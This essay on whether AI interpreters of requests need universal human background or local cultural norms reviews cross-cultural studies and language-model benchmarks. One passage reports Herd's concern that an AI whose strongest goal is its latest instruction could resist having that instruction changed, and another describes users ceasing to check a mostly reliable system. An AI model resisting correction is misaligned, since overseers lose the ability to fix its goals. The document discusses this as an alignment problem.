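Herd replies to this kind of objection that the system doesn't have to get everything right the first time. In the discussion below his 2025 essay, he concedes that following instructions perfectly "would demand a perfect understanding of our values". But he says following instructions tolerates mistakes far better than pursuing human values does, because the principal can spell out as much as she likes and the AI can ask as often as it needs to. If the florist's first wreath has lilies in it, the daughter can send it back.

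This is a good reply for wreaths. If the principal can catch mistakes, the interpreter needs only enough knowledge to keep them small.

The director must still know which mistakes will be small. A sensible rule would be to check before doing anything that can't be undone. Under that rule he would check before a cremation, but probably not before lifting a dead man onto a trolley, since he could lift him off again. To some Buddhist families, though, moving the body in the first hours after death can't be undone, so whether a step is reversible depends partly on what people think it does.

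A client can't fully avoid the problem by telling an interpreter to help as much as possible but do nothing when in doubt. That instruction only helps if the interpreter has doubts, and the nurse with the soap had none about washing. Doing nothing can also cause harm, for example by delaying a burial that a family wants done quickly.

Correction also depends on the principal paying attention. The literature on the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which a system is right so often that its user stops checking but is still wrong often enough to do serious harm. For example, a user might stop checking a system that gets 99% of its plans right, although one plan in a hundred could be a disaster.

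### Which individual?

By 2025 Herd had come to think that developers were more likely to try to build AI that follows instructions, but that they would find it harder to succeed. He worries partly that an AI whose strongest goal is its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction, which would undermine the argument that relies on people correcting the AI. He suggests giving the AI a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down on command at the top and the current task at the bottom, though he says this feels like "a clumsy hack". He also worries about foolish or malicious users, and about systems that developers train to follow some instructions and refuse others. These problems mainly concern how hard it is to build such an AI, which a later section discusses.

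Another problem Herd raises is that the AI has to know who its principal is. He asks what it should do if she is missing or dead, if someone impersonates her, or if authority belongs to a group whose members disagree. Funeral directors often deal with such disagreements. The daughter signs the contract, her eldest brother expects to take part in the arrangements, and their father may have left written wishes. Knowing the daughter well isn't enough for the director to tell whether hers is the only opinion that counts. He learns that from the law and from the customs of families like hers, so he needs local norms even to identify the individual he is supposed to be serving.

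A single person can also want incompatible things. One of Herd's readers gives the example of a man who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking. Suppose he asks an assistant to order him cigarettes. The request may be a lapse by someone who doesn't really want to smoke, or he may really want to smoke and be mistaken in trying to quit, perhaps because he is doing it to please other people. Learning more about him may not settle which interpretation is right, since he would behave the same way in either case.

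Herd could say that the assistant should order the cigarettes, because the man asked for them. In a reply to *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd agrees that people have little long-term intent, and says that he means "personal short-term intent", or roughly what someone meant by an instruction when giving it. This makes the smoker's case easier by adopting a rule about which of a person's wishes an assistant should obey, but the assistant can't discover that rule by studying the smoker.

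### How often people depart from custom

The individual view is right that people don't always want what their community expects. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tried to measure how people and language models weigh a custom against a personal preference. They took customs from two existing collections, covering 75 and 149 countries, and used a language model to write a plausible preference that conflicted with each one. For instance, a guest in India might prefer to start eating while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host.

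The human part of the study had 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who made 4,098 judgments on 63 of these situations. Participants said whether they themselves would choose to follow the custom or the preference, and which of the two most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

When the situation was set in their own country, participants said they would follow the custom 66.0% of the time and judged it the appropriate choice 69.3% of the time. The gap between what they would do and what they thought proper was small. It also ran in different directions when Borah and colleagues compared participants from the five countries over all the situations, at home and abroad:

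| Participants from | Would follow the preference themselves | Thought following the preference appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

On average, Brazilians were more willing to depart from custom than they thought proper, but South Africans and Americans held themselves to it more strictly than they thought necessary. So it isn't generally true that people recognise a norm and then make an exception for themselves. The averages also can't show how many individuals answered the two questions differently, because the answers of people who were easier on themselves and people who were stricter cancel out.

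Disagreement among compatriots is better evidence for the individual view. On situations in their own country, about 80% of participants on average chose the more popular answer, compared with 88% to 91% on situations abroad. Someone who always guessed the local majority's choice would be wrong for about one person in five. The true error rate may be higher, because Borah and colleagues measured agreement within groups, and in a very small group chance can make the majority look larger than it is. The instructions also identified which option followed the local expectation, but in nearly a third of cases from their own countries, participants said it wasn't what most people would consider appropriate. Either these customs are more negotiable than the collections imply, or the collections describe some of them incorrectly.

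The same study found mixed results on whether models enforce customs more rigidly than people do. On the survey questions, the Qwen, GPT and Llama models chose the custom more often than the human participants did, OLMo chose the preference much more often, and DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to the human rates. Most of these models were small, but the researchers also included bigger versions of five of them in a larger test that asked what the person in the situation *should* do. The bigger versions allowed the preference only 1.9% of the time when the guest wanted to depart from the custom and the host didn't, and only 26.2% of the time when both wanted to.

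Those numbers depend heavily on the wording. The small Mistral model allowed the preference less than 1% of the time in the larger test, but chose it 42.6% of the time when asked in the survey what it would do itself. Still, the prompts in the larger test stated everyone's preferences. When a model insisted on the custom even though host and guest both wanted to skip it, the prompt had already given it their preferences and it gave them too little weight, so more information about the individuals wouldn't have helped.

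The researchers' examples also show why an interpreter who knows a person's preference may still need to know the custom. In one, a Brazilian host offers coffee to a guest who avoids caffeine late in the day. Only 20% of the Brazilians who judged the situation would accept the coffee, though 80% thought accepting was appropriate. (The round percentages suggest that only a handful of people answered.) Suppose one of these Brazilians asked an assistant to write to her host beforehand to decline coffee. An assistant that knew only her preference might send a single line saying so. If it also knew that Brazilian hosts offer coffee to make guests welcome, it would thank the host warmly and perhaps ask for a glass of water instead.

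## What cross-cultural studies find about requests and values

Thanking the Brazilian host warmly while declining her coffee follows a local custom, but it may also reflect a wider expectation that people explain their refusals. Researchers have used home videos, questionnaires, experiments and old ethnographies to study how widespread that expectation is and, more broadly, whether anything all humans share helps one person interpret another's request.

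### Small favours at home

In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues analysed about 41 hours of video of people cooking, eating, doing housework and chatting with family, friends and neighbours. The 363 people spoke eight languages between them: Cha'palaa (Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (northern Australia), Polish, Russian and Siwu (Ghana). They had no assigned task, and the researcher was usually absent.

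The team looked for moments when one person got another to help straight away, whether by asking for a knife or by visibly struggling to reach a light switch. They found 1,100, about one every 2.3 minutes. People complied with 752 of these requests, refused 90 and ignored 108, a compliance rate of 79% across those 950. Relatives were no more helpful than friends. About three-quarters of the refusals came with a reason, such as "I'm busy", and only six were just "no". People who complied hardly ever explained why. Since people mostly explain what departs from expectations, this suggests that speakers of all eight languages expect others to grant small requests.

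Responses to requests also differed between languages. The odds that a Murrinhpatha speaker would ignore a request were about three times the average across the languages. One of the researchers speculates that ignoring people is a way of coping with "humbug", the constant demands for goods and services that Aboriginal Australians make of one another. English and Italian speakers more often said something like "sure" before they helped.

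The evidence for similarity across languages is weaker than the evidence that people comply with requests. The team sampled only 10 to 16 interactions and 6 to 19 refusals per language, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Its test of whether language affects how often people ask for help gave a p-value of 0.094, which does not show that language makes no difference.

The study is also better evidence of a shared willingness to help than of a shared understanding. A man who passes his sister the right knife may know which one she wants because he is human, because he grew up in a Lao village or because he has cooked with her for thirty years. Rossi and colleagues deliberately left out strangers, work meetings and service encounters, so everyone they filmed had local and often personal knowledge of the person asking, whereas the funeral director has neither when someone calls.

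Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, come closer to testing understanding. They paired 336 children aged four to nine from Germany, Namibia, Argentina, Bolivia and two communities in Kenya. One child played a marble game while the other, who had played it before, watched from a few metres away. At one point a container broke and spilled its marbles on the floor, and at another a box wouldn't open. The watching child could step in, explain what to do, do both or do nothing.

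The researchers estimate that children helped with the box between 75% and 88% of the time, depending on the society. They helped less with the marbles (45% to 76%), which the other child could easily pick up alone. In all six societies, older children helped less than younger ones with the marbles but just as much with the box. So children from very different places all learned to distinguish someone who is stuck from someone who isn't. An interpreter needs a similar skill to judge when to step in.

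How children helped varied more. German children explained how the box worked while opening it in an estimated 34% of cases, compared with 7% to 12% elsewhere. Zeidler and colleagues had expected German children to explain more, because German parents give a lot of spoken instruction. But the Germans were also the only urban group, so the cause could be city life or schooling.

These results support a shared layer of the kind Searle described, at least for problems that anyone can see, which the researchers deliberately chose. A child can see that a stuck box is a problem without knowing any customs, but an adult may need to know many customs to see that a nurse's offer to wash a dead man is a problem.

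### How people word requests

Listeners have to recognise a request before they can grant it. The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which began in 1984, studied how native speakers of different languages phrase requests and apologies. *Cross-cultural pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) presents its main results. The project covered eight languages, according to Bowe and Martin's *Speech acts and politeness across cultures*, though some of the eight were national varieties of English.

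Participants filled in the missing line of a written dialogue, a method that linguists call a *discourse completion test*. The dialogues varied in how well the speakers knew each other and which of them had more power. The researchers then sorted the core of each request into one of three types:

- direct, such as "Close the window"
- conventionally indirect, such as "Could you close the window?"
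- a hint, such as "Brr, it's cold in here"

Argentine Spanish and Hebrew speakers were among the most direct and Australian English speakers among the least, but conventionally indirect requests were the most common overall. Later studies using the same method found larger gaps. Tatton (2008), in *Could You, Perhaps, Pretty Please?*, a short review, cites one in which Persian speakers made direct requests 70% of the time and North American English speakers 12%.

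Persian speakers are not necessarily ruder. Ogiermann compared English, German, Polish and Russian requests in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* and argues that cultures differ in how they connect indirectness with politeness. If a Polish client says "Move the coffin closer", an English funeral director could wrongly think that she is annoyed with him. If an English client asks, "Would it be possible to have the service before noon?", a newcomer could think this was a question about the chapel's timetable. According to the review, people speaking a second language also tended to be more direct than native speakers, so the director may need to know something about the individual caller as well as her culture.

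*Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research* (Rose, 1992), which compares Japanese and English, criticizes the project for focusing on Western languages and relying on questionnaires. People may be more polite in writing than in conversation because they have time to think, as Tatton also suspects. More generally, *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (2018) warns that what people report about themselves is often a poor guide to what they do.

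The home recordings partly answer the second objection. In earlier work on the English and Italian recordings, members of the same team had noticed many requests phrased as questions, such as "Can you bring me a knife?", whereas the plain imperative was more common across the languages as a whole. So the difference in wording isn't just an effect of questionnaires. The three types of request are less clearly universal, because researchers who sort every answer into three categories will find those categories everywhere.

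This research clearly supports the view that an interpreter needs to know local norms. In this case, the norms help him recognise that the client wants an earlier service, and how strongly, but she has still told him very little about the service itself.

### Letter, purpose and intention

A listener who understands a request may still have to choose between its words and its purpose. In Wittgenstein's example, someone asked to teach children a game teaches them to gamble with dice, which fits the words but not what was meant. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues studied a similar choice about rules in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022). They asked people in 15 countries whether someone had broken a rule when its wording and purpose conflicted. For example, an ambulance that drives into a park violates the wording of a ban on vehicles but probably not its purpose.

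People mostly relied on a rule's literal wording to judge whether an act broke it. The strength of this tendency varied considerably between countries, because people differed in how much their moral opinion of the act affected their judgment. Legal experts relied on the wording even more than other people did. People also relied on it more when the researchers had them play a game in which two players tried to give matching answers without communicating. The researchers' explanation is that when people can't be sure they share the same values, the words are the easiest thing to agree on.

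This explanation suggests that the result shouldn't carry over to most requests. Many people have to apply a rule consistently without consulting one another, but a request usually goes to one person, who can ask what it means. The finding probably applies better to a funeral firm's written instructions to all its staff than to a daughter's request by phone. The finding still gives localists some support, since even the habit of reading for purpose is stronger in some countries than in others.

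In a 2016 paper, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied how much a person's intentions matter when others judge a wrong. They compared eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Participants heard stories in which someone committed a wrong, such as hitting someone, stealing or poisoning a well, either deliberately or by accident. People in all ten societies took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the degree varied widely between societies and also depended on the kind of wrong.

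*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), a review that Barrett co-wrote, describes another study, by McNamara and colleagues, that included Indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa Island, where a norm discourages people from speculating about others' minds. The iTaukei judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But when the experimenters first prompted participants to focus on the character's thoughts, the iTaukei changed their judgments more than the other groups did. They can evidently weigh intentions, though by default they may attend more to what happened.

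The review argues that people everywhere weigh mental states differently depending on the situation and their reason for judging, so the world shouldn't be divided into cultures that care about minds and cultures that don't. That fits everyday experience in Britain too, where a driver who dents a parked car has to pay for the repair even if he was careful.

These studies are about blame, so applying them to requests requires an inference. They suggest that "I was trying to do what you wanted" may excuse a mistake more readily in some places than in others. They also cast some doubt on the advice to work out what a person really wants. Where people consider it rude to speculate about someone's thoughts, an interpreter may do better to follow the person's words and local custom than to guess aloud at their motives.

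### Values that recur

Values could be more alike across cultures than manners are. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse think so, because they believe morality exists to solve problems of cooperation that arise in every society. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), they searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and recorded whether people in each society considered them good or bad. The material comprised 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published over three centuries.

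The last column below shows how well the researchers' coding agreed with the coding of a third person who didn't know the hypothesis. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Behaviour | Societies where researchers found it praised (of 60) | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 0.52 |
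| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | 0.14 |

"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 observations of how people in 60 societies judged cooperative behaviour, such as helping kin or respecting others' property. In 961 of them, the behaviour counted as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft from others as a show of dominance. But seven other passages about the Chuuk describe respecting property as good.

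The near-perfect score shows that no society in the sample condemned these behaviours as such, but not that all 60 praised all seven. The median was five per society. Curry and colleagues think much of the shortfall comes from sparse records, because they found more of the values in societies that anthropologists had described at greater length. The figure for fairness is low partly because they counted sharing only when it settled or prevented a dispute, whereas the third coder had counted ordinary sharing.

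The coding rules made a positive result fairly easy to get. Any mention of "property rights" counted, whoever held those rights and whatever they covered. The researchers acknowledge that societies differed a good deal in who could own what. They also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value, though their impression was that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse.

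Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Oliver Scott Curry (2024) used software to count morally relevant words in descriptions of another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most places. This supports the earlier result, but counting words is cruder than reading the descriptions, and Curry co-wrote both studies.

Critics who replied to the original paper mostly accepted the data but questioned whether the seven behaviours cover enough of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also care about sex, violence and the treatment of the dead, and he doubted that any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse. The authors replied that rules about disposing of corpses can protect others from infection, which is a form of cooperation. That could explain why every society has such rules, but not why a Buddhist family wants the body left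 undisturbed, so it wouldn't help a nurse decide what to do.

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, measures values with a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 of them, each with a short explanation. People rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their own life, and the answers fall into ten broad types. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared results from 63 nations, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 of them and larger groups of teachers and students from more than 50.

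The survey found that different nations rank values in a surprisingly similar order. In the 13 main samples, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) came first on average. Concern for everybody's welfare and the freedom to direct one's own life tied for second. Then came security, conformity, achievement, pleasure, excitement and tradition, with power last. On average, a nation's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with other nations' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

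The main exception was samples from Black African countries, which put conformity first and gave independence unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi warn that rating abstract values out of context doesn't suit everyone. In six samples, from Fiji, Thailand and three African countries, answers did not distinguish several of the ten types. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) may explain part of the reason. It reports that people in collectivist cultures more often justify moral judgments by convention, while people in individualist cultures more often use abstract principles. A questionnaire made up of abstract principles would then suit people in individualist cultures better.

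A high correlation can also hide real differences. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the groups differed reliably on eight of the ten value types. For example, teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students cared more about pleasure and excitement.

Later work gives some support to the view that the individual matters most. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined three large surveys and concluded that people across countries agree about values more than they disagree. Only conformity seemed to distinguish one culture from another. If that is right, a funeral director who learned his client's country would learn little about her general values, though he might learn a great deal about the kind of funeral she wants.

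### From a shared value to a particular request

A person's general values reveal little, while her country reveals much. This may be because, according to the European Social Survey (2023), which includes questions based on Schwartz's theory, most actions bear on several values at once. Going to church, for instance, may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, excitement and independence. The person is guided by how important these values are relative to one another.

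A simple model shows what this leaves out. Suppose that people choose the option with the highest score, where

score of an option = the sum, over all values, of (importance of the value × how well the option serves it)

Value surveys measure the first number in each pair, but the choice depends equally on the second, and much local knowledge is about that second number.

A Hindu daughter and an Orthodox Jewish daughter might both give religious duty an importance of 3 and low cost an importance of 1. Cremation is cheaper, so it gets the 1 point for cost in both cases. For the Hindu daughter, only cremation fulfils the religious duty, so cremation wins by 4 to 0. For the Jewish daughter, only burial does, so burial wins by 3 to 1. They would score the same on a survey of values, but a funeral director who gave them the same funeral would horrify one of them.

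People with different values can also reach the same decision. Suppose one sister gives tradition an importance of 3 and personal choice 1, and the other reverses these numbers. Their father, a devout Catholic, asked to be buried in the churchyard. Burial there respects both tradition and his choice, so it scores 4 with each sister, and the funeral director may never discover that they disagree. Similarly, people may word requests differently and get the same result. Persian and American speakers differ greatly on a questionnaire about asking someone to close a window, but such requests presumably work in both countries.

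People can therefore share values and still disagree about a request, or hold different values without trouble. The surveys still help with extreme cases. If nearly everyone ranks care for those close to them above power, an interpreter can be fairly confident that a client wouldn't want him to humiliate her mother to show who is in charge. Some agreement is more concrete. In a survey of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, listed in the supplement to the 60-society study, people broadly agreed on how serious various offences were and how severely to punish them. Such agreement is mostly about what nobody should do, the part of morality that Walzer called thin.

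It gives less guidance about what to do instead, even when the request names a shared value. Suppose two brothers ask a solicitor to divide their father's business fairly, and one of them has worked there three times as long as the other. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two critics of the cooperation study, describe a similar experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn money that they could split equally or in proportion to their work. Both players valued fairness, but each favoured the split that paid them more. The player who had done more work thought the proportional split was fairer, and the player who had done less preferred the equal one.

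Shared values can also conflict, and then people need to know which comes first. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the same study, gives an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son shouldn't report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian thinker Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both recognised duties to family and to justice, so a magistrate who knew only that a son accepted both duties couldn't tell whether to expect his testimony. Wong concludes that more than one way of settling such conflicts may be reasonable, without claiming that every way is.

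None of these studies directly tests what people rely on to interpret a stranger's request. The children in the marble game helped others from their own community, and respondents to the value surveys answered questions about themselves. A better test would give people from several societies the same vague request from someone in a society unfamiliar to all of them, then have that person judge the results. It would also record what the participants asked about before they began. If participants from Ghana, Poland and Laos all asked about the same things, they would probably be relying on something they shared.

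## How language models handle requests from less familiar cultures

Language models offer a rough test of whether the background needed to interpret a request is universal or local. They are trained on text from all over the world, but far more of it concerns some communities than others. If what all humans share is enough to supply the background, a widely trained model should cope fairly well with people who rarely appear in its training text. If the background is mostly local, the model should do badly with those people and improve when told the local norm. But a model may have learned the local norm and fail to use it, in which case its mistakes are weak evidence about where the background comes from.

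### Health questions that hint at a culture

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up a patient's customs from hints. It simulated 60 patients, ten for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), using health profiles that specialists had compiled from interviews with each community.

Real people don't all follow their community's customs, so the researchers randomly chose which of the culture's values each patient held. A value counted as 1 if the patient held it and −1 if not, and the average of the values behind a norm determined whether the patient followed it. For example, one Afghan norm is that a patient may hesitate to ask questions, which the researchers traced to respect for authority and to politeness. A patient with both values follows the norm (average 1), and a patient with neither avoids it (average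 −1). If a patient holds only one, the average is 0 and the norm doesn't count in the scoring.

Each patient then had 18 simulated conversations with an AI assistant. She never named her country, but her customs showed in her manner or in remarks, such as that she defers to her elders. Five models then answered 52 questions from real health forums as if this patient had asked them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote a checklist of how the advice should fit each patient's norms and marked the answers against it. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models, and it met these shares of the checklist items:

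| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Norms the patient follows | Norms the patient avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations, plus an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A direct statement of the patient's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The scores for norms that patients avoid are a poor measure of understanding, because GPT-5.2 got 47.3% when it knew nothing about the patient. Its ordinary advice happened to suit people who had dropped their community's customs. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a Western default. The scores for norms that patients follow tell us more. Eighteen conversations raised them by only three percentage points, while stating the norms raised them much further. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 90B showed the same pattern. (The fifth model, Qwen 3.5, often failed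 to produce an answer when it had extra material to read, so its scores mean little.)

Stating the norm therefore helped more than anything else the researchers tried. They had a list of the values behind each norm but didn't test giving a model only those values, so the experiment can't show whether a model could have worked out the norm itself.

Even when given the norms, GPT-5.2 met only about a fifth of the items on norms that patients follow. It may have ignored them, much as the models in the "Whose Norms?" study gave stated preferences too little weight. The checklists may also have demanded too much, since someone asking about a rash doesn't necessarily want the answer to deal with how her family makes decisions. When two people marked 50 answers by hand, they agreed with each other 74% of the time, but with GPT-5.2's marks only 64% and 62% of the time. The differences between the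 rows are more trustworthy than the scores.

The models did worst with Afghan patients, averaging 0.088 on a combined score from 0 to 1, and best with Māori patients. There are far fewer Māori than Afghans, but New Zealand institutions have written a great deal in English about Māori customs. Varadarajan and colleagues also suspect that uneven training data contributed to the gap, and add that Māori words and customs are distinctive enough for a model to detect. Each culture had its own list of norms, though, so some lists may have been harder.

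### When the literal reading is wrong

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people offer, refuse and insist without meaning their words literally. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger to be his guest this time. The passenger is expected to insist on paying, and one who thanks the driver and leaves has misunderstood the offer by taking it literally.

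*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios about such exchanges. Custom calls for taarof in 70% of them. For example, an employee whose boss offers him coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive should accept the traditional tea an employee has brought for everyone, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

Five models role-played each scenario in English: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each reply followed Iranian custom, and its judgments matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups. "Heritage speakers" in the table are people with a family connection to Persian who aren't native speakers.

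| Who replied | Correct when custom calls for taarof | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The non-Iranians did about as well on taarof as the best model, even though they presumably share with Iranians whatever all humans have in common. The groups are small, but this is fairly direct evidence that a common human background isn't enough to teach people this norm. Some of the non-Iranians may have guessed what Iranians would say but answered differently, since the researchers found that people avoided the expected reply when it felt rude or insincere.

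General politeness wasn't enough to get taarof right either. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for taarof. All five models did best in scenarios about gifts, probably because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also expects people to refuse a gift at first. If so, broad training helped where a Persian custom resembles customs that people elsewhere have written about, though such customs are still not universal.

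Some correct replies included wrong reasons. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o correctly declined, but on the grounds that sharing food was inappropriate given their genders. Gender has nothing to do with why a refusal is expected, and a model that relies on a made-up rule will get other cases wrong.

The models knew more about taarof than their English replies suggested. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points and Claude's by 25. Twelve worked examples raised Llama's score from 37.2% to 57.6%, and further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. The researchers didn't state the rule to the models or explain the values of deference and modesty behind it, so these results don't show which would have helped more.

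### Lacking knowledge and not using it

A model lacks a piece of cultural knowledge if it answers a direct question about it incorrectly. If it answers correctly but then gives advice that doesn't reflect the answer, it has the knowledge but fails to use it. Giving the model more information may fix the first problem but won't necessarily fix the second.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, compared what models know about taboos with how they behave. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked models directly about each taboo, then hid it inside a harmless-looking request, such as one for help with a message to go with the hat.

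When questioned in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised 27.2% of the taboos and avoided breaking them. It recognised another 68.2% but broke them anyway, and failed to recognise only about 5%. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, recognised but broke 63.2%.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models knew. GPT-4o-mini got only 76.1% of the individual direct questions right, and guessing would get half because they were yes-or-no questions. It also saw a taboo where there was none in 19.7% of control questions, such as whether one can give a green hat to a Saudi man. The test counts going along with a request as a failure, though the person might know about the taboo and want the hat as a joke. Still, two-thirds is a large share, and even under a much stricter test of knowledge, there would probably be many taboos that the model knew and broke.

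Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with simpler questions. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o says orange, but if the question mentions Japan it says green. (Japanese people speaking English often make the reverse mistake and say green, though they know that American pumpkins are orange.)

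In one study, researchers tested seven models on two-option questions, such as which of two names is more likely "here", in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They compared each question in the local language with an English version that first said where the user lived. Naming the country usually improved accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 for a multilingual model answering about Bengali culture. Most of the gap closed when the question was preceded by a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency. The models had the relevant facts but didn't infer from the language which country the question was about.

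When Veselovsky and colleagues asked language models for short stories, naming a country in the prompt made the stories more stereotyped and slightly more alike, with an especially small increase in similarity for GPT-4o. The researchers could avoid most of this by adjusting the model's internal state towards the local culture instead of mentioning it in the prompt. Ordinary users can't make this adjustment, so they have to choose between responses that overlook their culture and responses that overemphasize it.

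*The Masked Advantage* (2026) finds that models have better access to facts about a local culture when questioned in the local language, though their weak grasp of the language often hides this advantage. The study compares about 80 models in 13 places, using general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language. In an invented example, a model loses ten points on general questions when it switches from English to Bengali, but only four on questions about Bengali life. Its Bengali is weak, but using Bengali still gives it a six-point advantage in access to local facts. The study finds such an advantage in nearly every setting, which fits the improvement with Persian prompts.

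He and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, that models broke more taboos when the culture in question was closer to the one associated with the prompt's language. The two findings are compatible if a prompt in the local language helps a model recall a custom, while one in a foreign language makes it more likely to take customs into account at all. People may likewise check the etiquette before visiting Japan but not think about it at home. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models.

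Some failures clearly come from a lack of knowledge. In tests by He and colleagues, models answered direct questions about taboos more accurately for English-speaking, Protestant, Catholic and Confucian countries than for Orthodox Europe or West and South Asia. These studies probably underestimate the problem, because researchers can only test customs that someone has recorded. He and colleagues note that their collection lacks cultures with little online documentation or few speakers, which are the cultures a model is least likely to have learned about.

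### Telling the model the value, the norm or both

If a model could work out a local norm from a widely shared value, it wouldn't need to have read much about the community. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers took norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs, and used a language model to turn them into 9,261 everyday situations. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several errors. The norm is to avoid criticising people directly, the value behind it is avoiding harm or offence, and the right advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

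The researchers gave three models different combinations of the country, the value and the norm, and two other models judged whether their advice matched the norm. The table shows the share of advice that matched in the 3,495 situations to which the researchers had attached a value.

| What the model learned besides the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value | 64.3% | 60.8% | 75.1% |
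| The country | 62.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| The country and the value | 75.9% | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| The country, the value and the norm | 93.2% | 91.8% | 98.1% |

Stating the norm along with the country and the value added 9 to 17 points, with the smallest gain for Qwen, the largest model. So the models could only partly derive the norm from the country and the value, since otherwise stating it would have added nothing. This evidence is indirect because Arif and colleagues didn't trace how the models get from a value to a norm internally.

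Knowing a person's values helped the models more in recognising the right advice than in producing it. Given only the value and two options, they chose correctly between 82% and 94% of the time. When they had to write their own advice, they often missed the right answer. A funeral director would face the same difficulty with the Hindu and Jewish daughters who gave religious duty the same importance.

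Once a model had the norm, adding the value made little difference. Across all 9,261 situations, models given both the country and the norm scored 92.6% to 95.5%. These high scores are unsurprising because the judges marked the advice against the same norm, so the models had practically been given the answer. More surprisingly, models given the norm without the country scored only 76.0% to 82.4%. They were less likely to follow norms that went against their usual advice when they weren't told where the norm came from.

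When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. So while people in a value survey fall back on what most countries have in common, a model given no country falls back on the customs of the countries its training text covers most. A user from one of those countries could easily mistake these customs for common sense.

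### Asking for the norm first

A model might also supply the norms. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write the norms that apply to a question and gave them to a second model, which answered. A person asking for advice on sunscreen, for instance, might also be told what clothing is appropriate where they are. The researchers trained the norm-writing model on 1,290 examples covering 124 countries and regions, and did not change the answering model, Qwen3.5-4B.

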